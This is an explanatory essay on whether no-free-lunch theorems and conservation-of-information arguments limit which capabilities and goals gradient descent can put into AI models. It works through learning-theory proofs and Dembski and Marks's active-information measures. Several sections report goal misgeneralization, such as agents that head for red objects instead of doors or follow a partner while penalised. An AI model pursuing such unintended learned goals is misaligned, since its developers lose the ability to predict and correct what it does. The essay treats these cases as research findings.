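# Do No-Free-Lunch and Conservation-of-Information Results Limit What Training Can Instill in AI Systems?

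## The question and the terms it needs

No-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about learning and search. They show that every method, including random guessing, does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. According to a related family of arguments, called conservation of information, a search can hit its target more often than blind chance only by using information it got from somewhere else. Both ideas predate today's AI systems, but people now cite them as limits on gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all of them. Do theorems about learning in general restrict which capabilities and goals gradient descent can put into a model?

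Researchers disagree publicly about the capability half of this question. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject any definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that covers every computable task. They argue that the no-free-lunch theorem makes such a system infeasible, because a finite energy budget spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. Their co-author Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, had already called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, granted in reply that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. But he maintained that brains and AI models are general in the sense that matters, since their architecture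 could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. An online explainer, *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, goes further, arguing that the theorem has almost no bearing on AGI because it concerns functions generated by rolling dice, and inventing a new technology is nothing like guessing dice.

None of these people disputes the mathematics. They dispute what it applies to, and that depends on what training does.

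### How training works

A neural network is a large formula. It takes an input, such as text, passes it through layers of simple units, and produces an output, such as a probability for each word that might come next. Adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, set how strongly each unit affects the units after it. The parameters start out random, so at first the output is useless.

Training improves the numbers in small steps. Developers choose a loss, which is a score for how bad the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. For each parameter, the training software works out how fast the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly. The full list of these rates is the gradient. The software then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

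θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for a small step size. Gradient descent repeats this step many times on fresh batches. Anything the network ends up containing either helped to lower the loss or got there by accident, for instance from the random initial values of the parameters. Nobody writes a rule of grammar or a fact of chemistry into it.

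The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides the training of a general-purpose model into two main stages. In pretraining, developers give the model broad knowledge by training it on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For a language model, the task is mostly to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

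Post-training then refines the model. Supervised fine-tuning continues training in the same way on a smaller, chosen dataset. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a correct answer to copy. The model produces outputs, each output gets a reward, and the parameter updates make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly.

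Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for example, are two configurations of one model that Anthropic pretrained on public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data written by other models, according to their system card (2026). Anthropic then post-trained the model extensively, aiming for an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Information enters such a model through the people who wrote the text, the people who rate answers, the people who write the automatic checks, earlier models, and the engineers who chose the architecture. Anyone who wants to trace a model's abilities back to what people put into it has to count all of these sources.

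### Learners, inductive bias and priors

A learner is a procedure that takes training data and returns a function from inputs to outputs. The theorems cover learners as different as gradient descent on a particular network and a rule that ignores the data and answers "yes" to every input.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example in which a learner predicts whether bowls of oatmeal are tasty. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. The training set contains six of these kinds, each labelled tasty or not tasty, and the learner must return a function that labels all eight. The function's off-training-set error is its error rate on the two kinds the learner has not seen, so here it can only be 0, ½ or 1.

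In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) states the theorems in terms of this error. Most learning theory measures error over all inputs, including those in the training set. By that measure, a learner that memorises the labels of six of the eight bowls and guesses the other two has a fairly low error, even though it has learned nothing about the two it guessed.

There are four ways to label the two unseen kinds, and each fits the training data perfectly, so the data cannot determine which one the learner returns. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the training data equally well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show how easily people overlook their own bias. Their example is a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic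 that wraps round at 19, that sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit these three observations exactly, but the first sends 0 to 0 and the second sends 0 to 9. The natural guess is that 0 goes to 0, but the preference for the simpler formula comes from the person guessing, not from the observations.

In a neural network, the bias comes from several sources, including the architecture, the step size and how the starting weights are drawn. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how two settings of the parameters can both do well on the training data and still differ on new data. Which one training reaches depends on the model's inductive biases and on chance, including the random starting weights.

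A prior expresses the same preference as probabilities: it is the probability that a learner in effect gives each function before it sees the data. Some statisticians state their priors explicitly, but the prior in gradient descent is implicit. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy model of evolution, in which each creature in an enormous population is hard-wired to compute one function. Every day brings one input, and the creatures that answer wrongly die. After three days all the survivors fit the data, but how many answer correctly on day four depends on the starting population. If every possible function was equally common at the start, the survivors do no better than chance. If simple functions were more common, the survivors do well whenever the true function is simple. The starting population is the prior, and although no one chose it, it determines whatever the three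 days of data leave open.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that learning the right bias from earlier problems is itself a learning problem, with the same gap between seen and unseen cases, so some bias must be there from the start. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also accept that a procedure whose only input is data must have an inductive bias, although they reject the conclusion that all learning algorithms are equally unjustified.

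### Counting in bits

The usual unit for measuring what training can supply is the bit. One bit is the amount of information needed to cut a set of equally likely possibilities in half.

With eight kinds of oatmeal, each tasty or not, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labelings. If all are equally likely, the first label halves the possibilities to 128, the second leaves 64, and after six labels 4 remain. A training set of six labels therefore supplies six of the eight bits needed to identify the full labeling. More generally, an observation that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. Pretraining loss is measured the same way. If a model gave the true next word a probability of 1/8, its loss on that word is three bits.

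This calculation depends on the 256 labelings being equally likely. If the learner knew in advance that all eight kinds have the same label, only two labelings would be possible, and a single bowl would determine the labels of all eight. The learner would need one bit of data instead of eight, because its prior would already supply the other seven, log2(256/2).

### Training objective and learned objective

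The training objective is the loss or reward that training optimises. The learned objective is the goal that best predicts what the trained model does, including in situations absent from training. The two can differ, so a model rewarded for X may not have X as its learned objective.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which developers train an agent to navigate mazes and reward it for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward in every training maze. If the developers then put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may head for a door or for a red object, and they cannot tell which from its perfect training record.

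The reward formula has no effect at that point because it is no longer in use. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a finished model's outputs depend only on its internal workings, and that the training objective mattered only because it helped select those workings. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning. Rewarding a network for picking up trash strengthens whatever inside it recognises trash and goes after it, but the network does not necessarily come to value reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise concludes from experiments with trained agents that optimising a model for an objective does not guarantee that the model will pursue it.

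The learned objective is what Hubinger and colleagues call a "behavioral objective", the one a system's behaviour appears to optimise. They distinguish this from an objective that the system represents internally and uses to search among options, which the definition here does not require. On a trivial reading, even a bottle cap pursues the goal of behaving like a bottle cap, so attributing a goal to a model is informative only when it predicts something that a list of the model's past actions would not.

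What the developers want is also distinct from what they reward. Anthropic's constitution describes an intended goal, which the rewards in post-training are meant to capture. A reward can fail to do so, but even one that captures the goal perfectly doesn't solve the maze problem.

### Why a limit on capabilities need not be a limit on goals

A capability is something a model can do, and a goal is something it tends to bring about. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, gets it to perform the task well, though they call this definition provisional. They count its behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without any tuning.

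They also describe an agent that could pursue the wrong goal while remaining capable. It learned by reinforcement in a simulated 3D world, where the task was to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of capability. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent still steered skilfully through the obstacles, but it followed the bot and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe the penalties. The reward had been correct throughout training, since the agent earned it only for the right order.

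Training corrects an agent's false beliefs about its environment more reliably than it corrects an unintended objective. An agent with false beliefs about its surroundings makes mistakes that repeatedly lose it reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a theorem of Richens and Everitt that an agent that is robustly capable in an environment must have learned how that environment works, including its causes and effects. But the theorem takes the agent's goal as given. The paper calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives when the same policies are optimal for both under all the training conditions. In an ambiguous environment, an agent can adopt the unintended objective and remain just as capable.

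*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent with two learned parts, one that predicts what will happen and one that scores the outcomes. Better predictions make the agent's plans more competent but do not correct faulty scoring, and an agent pursuing the wrong outcome can do more damage if it plans well.

Skill and goal also differ in how many bits it takes to specify them. If "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" are equally likely beforehand, one bit is enough to decide between them, far less than it takes to specify how to navigate a world full of obstacles. But an episode in which the partner always visits the spheres in the right order doesn't help decide, because both goals lead to the same behaviour. Training can therefore provide a lot of information about how to navigate without providing any about which goal to pursue.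 Likewise, a theorem that limited how well the agent could navigate would not determine which goal it was pursuing.

### Three views of what the theorems imply

One view is that training yields no more than was put in, so anything a trained model can do or pursue must come from information in its data, rewards or design.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks have inductive biases that suit it. On this rival view, the theorems therefore do not limit training in practice.

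According to the remaining view, the training data do not determine which goal a model learns, because many goals fit the same data. Some defenders of this view count those goals to estimate which kind a model will probably acquire.

A person can hold more than one of these views. For example, they could believe that real problems are simple enough for neural networks to master and also that the data don't determine the goal, because "reach a door" and "reach something red" are both simple.

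## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Several results share the name "no-free-lunch theorem". Some only count possibilities, so they hold in any world. Others compare learners' average performance, which requires an assumption about how much weight to give each possible problem. Much of the dispute over what the theorems mean for real learners concerns that assumption.

### Counting the functions that fit

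Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and a learner has observed its output at m of them. Ebtekar and colleagues start by counting the functions that fit these observations. There are k^(n−m) of them, and at any unseen input, k^(n−m−1) of them give any particular output.

To prove this, we can write each function as a table with one row for each of the n inputs. The observations fix m rows. Each of the other n − m rows can hold any of the k outputs, so k^(n−m) tables fit the observations. Requiring a particular output for one unseen input fixes one more row and leaves k^(n−m−1) tables, whichever output we choose.

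In the example with arithmetic modulo 19, n and k are both 19 and m is 3. There are 19¹⁶, or about 288 quintillion, functions that send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. They split equally among the 19 possible answers at 0, with about 15 quintillion functions giving each answer. The line f(x) = x and the cubic, which multiplies out to x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, both fit the three observations, so the observations don't favour the line.

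The line and the cubic each belong to a family of 361 functions, so family size alone is no reason to prefer the line. Learning theory recommends small families because a large one can fit almost any data and then fail on new inputs. There are only 19² = 361 straight lines, compared with 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But there are also only 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and the cubic is one of them. Whichever of the two is the true function, a learner restricted to its family does well and a learner restricted to the other family does badly.

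The second family looks like cheating because Ebtekar and colleagues built it from the observations, but you can't tell that from its size or from the standard measures of how flexible a family is. One such measure, the Natarajan dimension, helps determine how many examples a learner needs when there are more than two labels. Ebtekar and colleagues show that it stays the same if one relabels the outputs separately at each input, as when one adds x³ − 4x² to every straight line. Preferring low-degree polynomials is not a safe rule either, because they fit some easily described functions badly, such as the one that gives 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest.

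The counting argument still applies when functions are tested on held-out data. Suppose a statistician draws functions at random from those that fit the training data, tests each on some further inputs, and keeps the first that passes. The test inputs then serve as extra training data, and on inputs outside both sets, the chosen function does no better than chance.

### The averaged theorem

The count becomes a claim about performance once every function gets equal weight. Wolpert (1996) used this kind of average to compare learners in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state the theorem for problems with two labels. In their version, every learner has an expected error of exactly ½ on inputs outside the training set, averaged uniformly over all ways of labelling the inputs. This holds for any training set that leaves some input unseen.

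The oatmeal example shows why. Once the learner has seen six of the eight kinds of bowl, four labelings remain possible. Whatever the learner predicts for the two unseen kinds, it gets both right in one labeling, exactly one right in two, and neither right in one, so its average error is ½. The same is true for every set of six labels it might have seen, so the average over all 256 labelings is also ½.

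The theorem also covers noisy labels, where each kind of bowl has its own probability of being tasty. The average then gives equal weight to every value of that probability between 0 and 1. The inputs can come from any distribution, since only the labels need to be averaged uniformly.

Good and bad results are also equally common for every learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with a forecaster who predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 forecasting rules. Every rule, including those that predict a tasty bowl after two bad ones, is right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and on no days in one history.

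Schaffer, citing Wolpert's earlier work, published a version of the no-free-lunch result in 1994 as "a conservation law for generalization performance". Under this law, a learner that beats chance on some problems must fall below chance on others by the same total. The law is about performance and is separate from the claim called conservation of information.

The best-known illustration compares cross-validation, a standard way to choose among learners, with anti-cross-validation. Both train each candidate on part of the data and test it on the rest, but cross-validation picks the one with the lowest error and anti-cross-validation the one with the highest. Under the uniform average, both methods do equally well on unseen inputs.

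That sounds absurd, and critics soon traced the absurdity to the averaging. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Rao and colleagues showed in 1995 that Schaffer's law is trivial, because if both labels are equally likely at an unseen input, any guess is right half the time. They described this setting as a "uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

The theorem also has to be consistent with learning theory's guarantees. If a learner picks, from a finite family of functions, the one with the fewest errors on n training examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best function in the family by at most √(ln|F| / 2n), where |F| is the size of the family. With a million functions and 100,000 examples, the bound is about 0.8 percentage points. It holds whatever the true labels are, provided the examples are independent draws from one distribution. The same bound limits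 how far a learner that picks the function with the *most* training errors can be, in expected error, from the worst function in the family. Yet the theorem gives both learners an average error of ½.

Part of Wolpert's answer is that these guarantees count errors on all inputs, including those in the training set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that including them often makes a negligible difference. If each input consists of 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally likely and there are fewer than a million examples, the error on all inputs differs from the error on unseen inputs by less than about one in a million on average. Their own explanation is that, under the uniform average, the best and worst functions in the family both have errors close to ½. The guarantee still holds, but even the best function is barely better than guessing. If the family contains a function with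 low error, the ordinary learner comes close to that error, unlike the perverse one.

Wolpert also objects that the guarantees hold the true function fixed and average over training sets, whereas someone with a single training set wants to know which functions are probable given those data. Working that out requires an assumption about how probable each function was before seeing the data. Without such an assumption, a low training error doesn't support a low error on inputs outside the training set, even when the family of functions is small and the training set is large.

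### The worst-case theorem

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's 2014 textbook contains a theorem that doesn't assume all problems are equally likely. For any learner that predicts yes-or-no labels, and any training-set size up to half the number of inputs, there is a problem on which the learner's expected error is at least ¼ but another learner's error is zero. Error here covers all inputs, seen and unseen.

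The proof uses the uniform average only to show that a hard labeling exists. If n training examples are drawn from 2n equally likely inputs, at least n inputs are unseen. Averaged over all labelings, the learner is wrong on half the unseen inputs, so its average error over all the inputs is at least ¼. Its expected error must therefore be at least ¼ on at least one labeling. The rival that succeeds on that labeling can ignore the data and always return it.

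The learner also has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error of ⅛ or more on this problem. If p is that chance, the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8, which reaches ¼ only if p is at least 1/7.

This theorem holds even in a very regular world, but its conclusion is weaker than Wolpert's. Every learner fails on some problem, though that problem may never arise in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the lesson worth keeping is that "there is no universal data-only learning algorithm", where a "data-only" algorithm is one whose only input is data.

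They also cite results collected by the philosopher Gordon Belot on predicting endless sequences of bits. Under several definitions of success, for every computable predictor there is another that succeeds on all the same sequences and on others too. So some predictors are strictly better than others even though none is best, and the lack of a universal learner does not make all learners equal.

### The theorem for search

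A search procedure looks for an input where a function has a good value, and it learns about the function only by evaluating it at one point after another. In 1997, Wolpert and Macready proved a no-free-lunch theorem for procedures that never revisit a point and choose each new one using all the values found so far. All such procedures perform equally well on average over all functions from a finite set of points to a finite set of values. This holds for any performance measure that depends only on the sequence of values found.

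This follows from counting tables, as before. Among the functions that fit the record so far, every value is equally common at every unvisited point, so the odds of finding a given value are the same whichever point the procedure picks next. On average, a procedure that tries to go downhill therefore finds low points no sooner than one that tries to go uphill.

The ban on revisiting points limits which procedures the theorem covers. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that procedures that revisit points violate the theorem's conditions.

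Schumacher, Vose and Whitley sharpened the result in 2001 by proving that all procedures perform equally over a set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if, for every function it contains, it also contains every function made by shuffling which input gets which value.

For example, suppose a coin is in one of three boxes. The set of three possibilities is closed under permutation, because shuffling the boxes only moves the coin to another box. A searcher opens two boxes on average to find the coin, whatever order it uses. Now suppose the coin is never in the third box. The set is no longer closed, because a shuffle could put the coin there. A searcher that opens the third box last needs 1.5 openings on average, and one that opens it first needs 2.5.

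In this example each remaining possibility is equally likely. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* includes that condition in the sharpened theorem and then extends the theorem to unequal probabilities. Algorithms still perform equally if functions that are shuffles of one another have the same probability.

*On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, by Igel and Toussaint, counts the sets of problems that meet the closure condition. Shuffling the eight kinds of oatmeal can change which kinds are tasty but not how many are. That number runs from 0 to 8, so the 256 labelings fall into nine groups. A closed set must include or exclude each group as a whole, so there are 2⁹ − 1 = 511 non-empty closed sets. There are 2²⁵⁶ − 1 non-empty sets of labelings in total, so about 4 in every 10⁷⁵ are closed. (The paper prints a smaller fraction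 for this case, but its formula gives the one here.) For |X| inputs and |Y| outputs, the number of non-empty closed sets is 2^C − 1, where C is the number of ways to choose |X| items from |X| + |Y| − 1.

This rarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation treats every set of problems as equally likely to matter in practice, the same sort of uniform weighting that critics reject in the theorem. Igel and Toussaint ask whether the rare closed sets might be the important ones, and give a better argument that these sets are not. In most practical problems some inputs are neighbours, and the function cannot jump by the largest possible amount between neighbours. Shuffling the values can put the highest and lowest side by side, so a set of functions with such a limit isn't closed under permutation, and some search procedures outperform others on it. The same is true of a set of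 functions with a limit on the number of local minima, which are points lower than all their neighbours. But knowing that either limit holds isn't enough to work out which procedure to use.

### Learning from past problems which bias to use

The same counting argument applies to choosing a learner by its record on past problems, since that choice is also an inference from past cases to new ones.

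Ebtekar and colleagues consider a learner that will meet N problems in order, each a function from n inputs to k outputs. After the learner has seen the first m functions in full, k^((N−m)n) complete sequences fit what it has seen. Each of the kⁿ possible functions comes next in k^((N−m−1)n) of those sequences.

The proof reuses the earlier one. If each function has its own number, from 1 to kⁿ, the sequence of problems is itself a function from positions to numbers. It has N inputs and kⁿ possible outputs, so the first count applies directly. In the modulo-19 case, even if every problem so far has been a straight line, by this count the next one could still be any of the 19¹⁹ functions, about 2 × 10²⁴.

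Wolpert makes the same point with an example of two professors. On most past problems, Professor Smith's search procedures have beaten Professor Jones's. One forecaster expects Smith to keep winning, and another expects the pattern to reverse. The two forecasters are right equally often across all possible futures, even if Jones always submits a random search. A track record helps only if future problems resemble past ones. That assumption is reasonable, but justifying it from the track record alone would be circular.

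### Whether the results rest on a uniform prior

The usual objection is that real problems are nothing like a uniform draw from every possible function. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that this objection doesn't favour any particular learner. He is answering the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who reads him as giving the uniform prior a special status.

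The reply relies on a formula that Wolpert puts at the centre of the theory. For search, it reduces to

expected performance = Σ P(f) × (performance on f)

where the sum runs over all functions f, and P(f) is the probability that f is the function to be searched. The probabilities describe the world, and the performance scores describe the procedure. A procedure does well if its high scores fall on probable functions. Wolpert gives a similar formula for learning. Knowing that the probabilities are unequal doesn't reveal which functions are the probable ones, so it doesn't show whose scores line up with them.

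Wolpert then proves a theorem that averages over priors as well as functions. If learner A beats learner B under some priors, B must beat A under the others by the same total. In the proof, averaging uniformly over every possible prior gives each function the same weight, by symmetry. Expected performance is a weighted sum, so the average over all priors equals the performance under the uniform prior, where the learners are equal.

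Sterkenburg and Grünwald are unconvinced, because weighting every prior equally needs justification just as the uniform prior did. The proof supports their objection. It reduces the average over priors to the uniform prior, so anyone who thought the uniform prior irrelevant has no new reason to change their mind.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also disagree with Wolpert about who must justify their assumptions. In 1996 Wolpert argued that anyone using a learner must show that the true prior is one on which it beats random guessing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify the uniform prior, or the assumption that the universe assigns probabilities to learning problems at all. In the 2021 paper Wolpert answers that he makes no claim about how the universe works and uses the uniform average only as a mathematical tool. He had already written in 1996 that he was not claiming all algorithms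 are equivalent in practice.

Wolpert applies the theorem to cross-validation. Suppose cross-validation and anti-cross-validation must each choose between a learner that always predicts the more common training label and one that always predicts the less common label. If every input has the same label, cross-validation picks the first learner and is always right, while anti-cross-validation picks the second and is always wrong. The two methods give opposite answers, so their error rates add up to 1. Since anti-cross-validation averages ½ over all priors, there must be other priors under which it beats chance and cross-validation does worse than chance. Wolpert grants, however, that it is difficult to produce functions on which anti-cross-validation wins. The theorem rules out a proof that cross-validation is better in every possible world, but it gives no reason to expect anti-cross-validation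 to win in ours.

### The free lunches Wolpert accepts

In a 1996 companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert also argues that some learners can be better than others even if we assume nothing about the world.

Some of these advantages come from how one scores errors. The averaged theorem requires a loss under which every guess has the same expected loss when all answers are equally likely. Counting right and wrong answers has this property, but squared error does not. If the answer is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, a learner that always guesses 1 has an average squared error of 2/3, while one that always guesses 0 has an average of 5/3, even though neither has learned anything from data.

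Two learners with the same average error can still differ when compared problem by problem. Suppose there are only five problems. Learner A's error rates on them are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent, and learner B's are 70, 30, 40, 50 and 60. Both have the same five scores, but A beats B by 40 points on the first problem, while B never beats A by more than 10. Someone who wants to avoid doing much worse than the alternative would choose A. Wolpert calls these "head-to-head" distinctions and speculates that they might one day justify preferring cross-validation to its opposite.

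Wolpert puts Schurz's main evidence in this category. It comes from the branch of learning theory that studies how to combine the advice of several forecasters. Some procedures that track each forecaster's past successes are guaranteed to score not far below the best forecaster on any sequence of events. Schurz thinks these guarantees solve David Hume's problem of how experience can justify predictions. Wolpert accepts the guarantees but denies that they solve Hume's problem, because under conventional Bayesian decision theory a head-to-head advantage is no reason to prefer one method over another. He also accepts that there are free lunches in co-evolution.

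### Learners that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the theorems misdescribe many standard methods. The theorems treat a learner as a rule whose only input is data, but many methods also need input from the user. A method that picks the best-fitting function from a family needs the family, and Bayesian learning needs a prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call such methods "model-dependent", where the model is the family or prior, and say a method should be judged by how well it does relative to the model it was given.

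By that standard, methods differ a great deal. A learner that minimises training errors approaches the best function in its family, while one that maximises them approaches the worst. A simple form of cross-validation has a similar guarantee. It trains m candidate learners on half of n examples and uses the other half to choose among them. The expected error of the chosen function exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln m / n), which is about 2.6 percentage points with 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples. Anti-cross-validation approaches the worst candidate instead, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald say they cannot imagine a condition that would yield an interesting guarantee in its favour.

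All of this is consistent with the theorems. Once the user supplies a family, the method and the family together form a data-only learner, which has a bias and fails on some problems. The same method might succeed on such a problem with a different family. The choice of family still needs a justification, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that tracing that justification back soon leads out of machine learning and into Hume's general problem of induction.

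Their defence is weakest for neural networks, as they acknowledge. For a neural network, the supplied family is all the functions its architecture can compute. This family can represent almost any continuous function, so it has hardly any bias. Billions of different weight settings may fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent tends to reach particular kinds, such as settings where small changes to the weights barely alter the predictions. The bias therefore comes from the architecture and the training procedure together, and nobody states it beforehand. Networks from the same family can behave very differently on new inputs, so we can conclude little about a trained network from a guarantee relative to its family.

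### What every version assumes

All of these theorems treat a learner or search procedure as a rule that turns observations into an answer or a next step. Their requirements for the set of possible problems differ. The learning theorems require that the unseen inputs could have any labels, whatever the seen labels were. The worst-case version needs nothing more, but the averaged version also needs these possible labelings to have equal weight, or at least a suitable symmetry. The sharpened search theorem requires only that the set of functions be closed under permutation and that functions that are shuffles of one another be equally likely. It holds in the coin example, even though finding the coin reveals what is in every other box. If all eight kinds of oatmeal must have the same label, the learning theorems fail because the label of one bowl determines the rest. The search theorem still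 holds because it makes no difference which bowl a searcher tries first.

The proofs concern whether outputs are correct or how good the objective values are, not what goals a system would pursue. They apply to gradient descent only because they apply to every possible rule, so the results don't depend on how it updates weights or where it starts.

The theorems also don't account for how much computation a learner uses. A learner that needs longer than the age of the universe to produce its answer counts the same as one that finishes in a second. The search theorem counts each evaluation of the function but not the computation between evaluations. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a finite energy budget cannot cover infinitely many tasks, but the budget is a premise they have added.

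## The view that training cannot yield more information than was put in

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and Robert Marks, an electrical engineer at Baylor University, developed the best-known version of this view. They accept that no search beats blind search on average, but they also ask how large an advantage successful searches had and where it came from.

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, apply the term "conservation of information" to optimisation, machine learning and evolutionary computing. They start from the physicist Leon Brillouin's remark that a computing machine "does not create any new information" but usefully transforms what people already know. They argue that versatile algorithms work because programmers build knowledge of the problem into them, often knowledge so familiar that nobody notices it.

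### Measuring a search's advantage

Let p be the chance that a blind search hits its target, and q the chance that an assisted search does. Dembski and Marks define three quantities:

- endogenous information, −log₂ p, is the difficulty of the problem for a blind search
- exogenous information, −log₂ q, is the difficulty that remains with assistance
- active information, log₂(q/p), is the difference between the two

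Suppose the target is one item among 2²⁰, or about a million. A single blind guess succeeds with probability p = 2⁻²⁰, so the endogenous information is 20 bits. If an assisted search succeeds half the time, q = ½ and the exogenous information is 1 bit. The active information is the difference, 19 bits.

Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9. Eight different guesses open it with probability 8 in 100,000, which is 13.6 bits of difficulty. If the searcher is told that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and the difficulty with eight guesses falls to 8.6 bits. The tip supplies 5 bits because it cuts the possibilities by a factor of 32. If the searcher is falsely told that the digits are all odd, the search never succeeds, and its active information is minus infinity.

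The measure also increases with the number of guesses. Dembski and Marks show that Q blind guesses have about log₂ Q bits of active information compared with one blind guess, as long as success remains unlikely. So 1,024 guesses among the million items have 10 bits, although the searcher knows nothing about where the target is.

They and their critics most often use the example of a program from Richard Dawkins's book *The Blind Watchmaker*. It starts with 28 random characters, makes altered copies, and keeps the copies closest to METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. Each character is one of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, about 10⁴⁰. The biologist Joe Felsenstein calculates in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009) that one version of the program needs only about 728 tries, which gives it about 124 bits of active information.

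Dembski and Marks trace those bits to the feedback. The program compares each string with the target, so the target is already in the code. They also analyse a search whose feedback shows which letters are right. It can find a phrase of any length in at most 26 queries by trying one letter in every position, keeping the matches, and moving on to the next letter.

### The search for a search

If the advantage comes from having a good search, someone has to find that search. Dembski (2006), in *The Conservation of Information*, compares a good search to a treasure map. A map that leads straight to the treasure on a large island makes digging easy, but most conceivable maps lead somewhere else, so picking the right one is also a search problem.

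To turn this into a theorem, we can describe each search only by X, its probability of hitting the target. Drawing a search at random then amounts to drawing a number X between 0 and 1. We assume that X averages p, the probability that a blind search succeeds, so running a randomly drawn search is no better than searching blindly.

Now let r be the chance of drawing a search that succeeds with probability at least q. These searches contribute at least r × q to the average of X. The others cannot contribute less than zero, so

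r × q ≤ p, and therefore r ≤ p/q

This is Markov's inequality, a standard result about averages. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ r ≥ log₂(q/p)

The left side is the difficulty of finding a good search by blind drawing, and the right side is the active information that the search supplies. The difficulty is at least as large as the active information. In the example with a million items, at most one draw in 2¹⁹ yields a search that succeeds half the time, so the difficulty is at least 19 bits.

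Finding the good map can take exactly 19 bits of information. If the items form 2¹⁹ pairs and each map names one pair, from which the searcher picks an item at random, then one map succeeds half the time and the others always fail. The average success rate is 2⁻²⁰, as the theorem requires, and a blind draw finds the good map with probability 2⁻¹⁹.

Dembski proved the theorem for a search that always succeeds and extended it in a remark to searches that succeed with any probability q. The argument also applies to the search for a search for a search, so moving up a level never reduces the total information required.

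The derivation is correct, but it depends on the premise that searches succeed with probability p on average. In 2006 Dembski included this premise in his definition of a random higher-level search. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, derive it for one way of drawing searches, where each search is a probability distribution over the items and is drawn uniformly from all such distributions. This treats every item alike, so the average distribution is uniform and hits the target with probability p.

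Drawing searches this way makes good ones far rarer than Markov's inequality requires. With K items and one target, the chance of drawing a distribution that gives the target a probability of at least q is (1 − q)^(K−1). For q = ½ and 2^20 items (about a million), finding such a search takes 1,048,575 bits, while the inequality requires only 19. Dembski and Marks present this as a stronger result, in which the information needed grows exponentially with the active information. But the target and the advantage are the same in both cases, and only the collection of possible searches has changed. The inequality sets a minimum, and the actual number of bits depends on which alternatives one counts and how one weights them.

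Dembski (2026), in *The Universe Doesn't Do Charity*, gives a shorter version that he calls the offloading inequality:

P(E) ≥ P(E|F) × P(F)

Here E is an improbable event and F is whatever made it likely. Dividing by P(E|F) gives the same bound as before, with P(E) as p and P(E|F) as q. For example, a fair die shows a six with probability 1/6 and an even number with probability 1/2. Given an even number, the probability of a six is 1/3. An even number is more likely than a six, and Dembski grants that F can be more likely than E when F does not guarantee E. But the probability of getting a six by way of an even number is still 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6.

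### What Dembski and Marks conclude

The programme comes from the intelligent design movement, which holds that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things. Biologists overwhelmingly reject this claim. Dembski is a founding fellow of the Center for Science and Culture at the Discovery Institute, the movement's main organisation.

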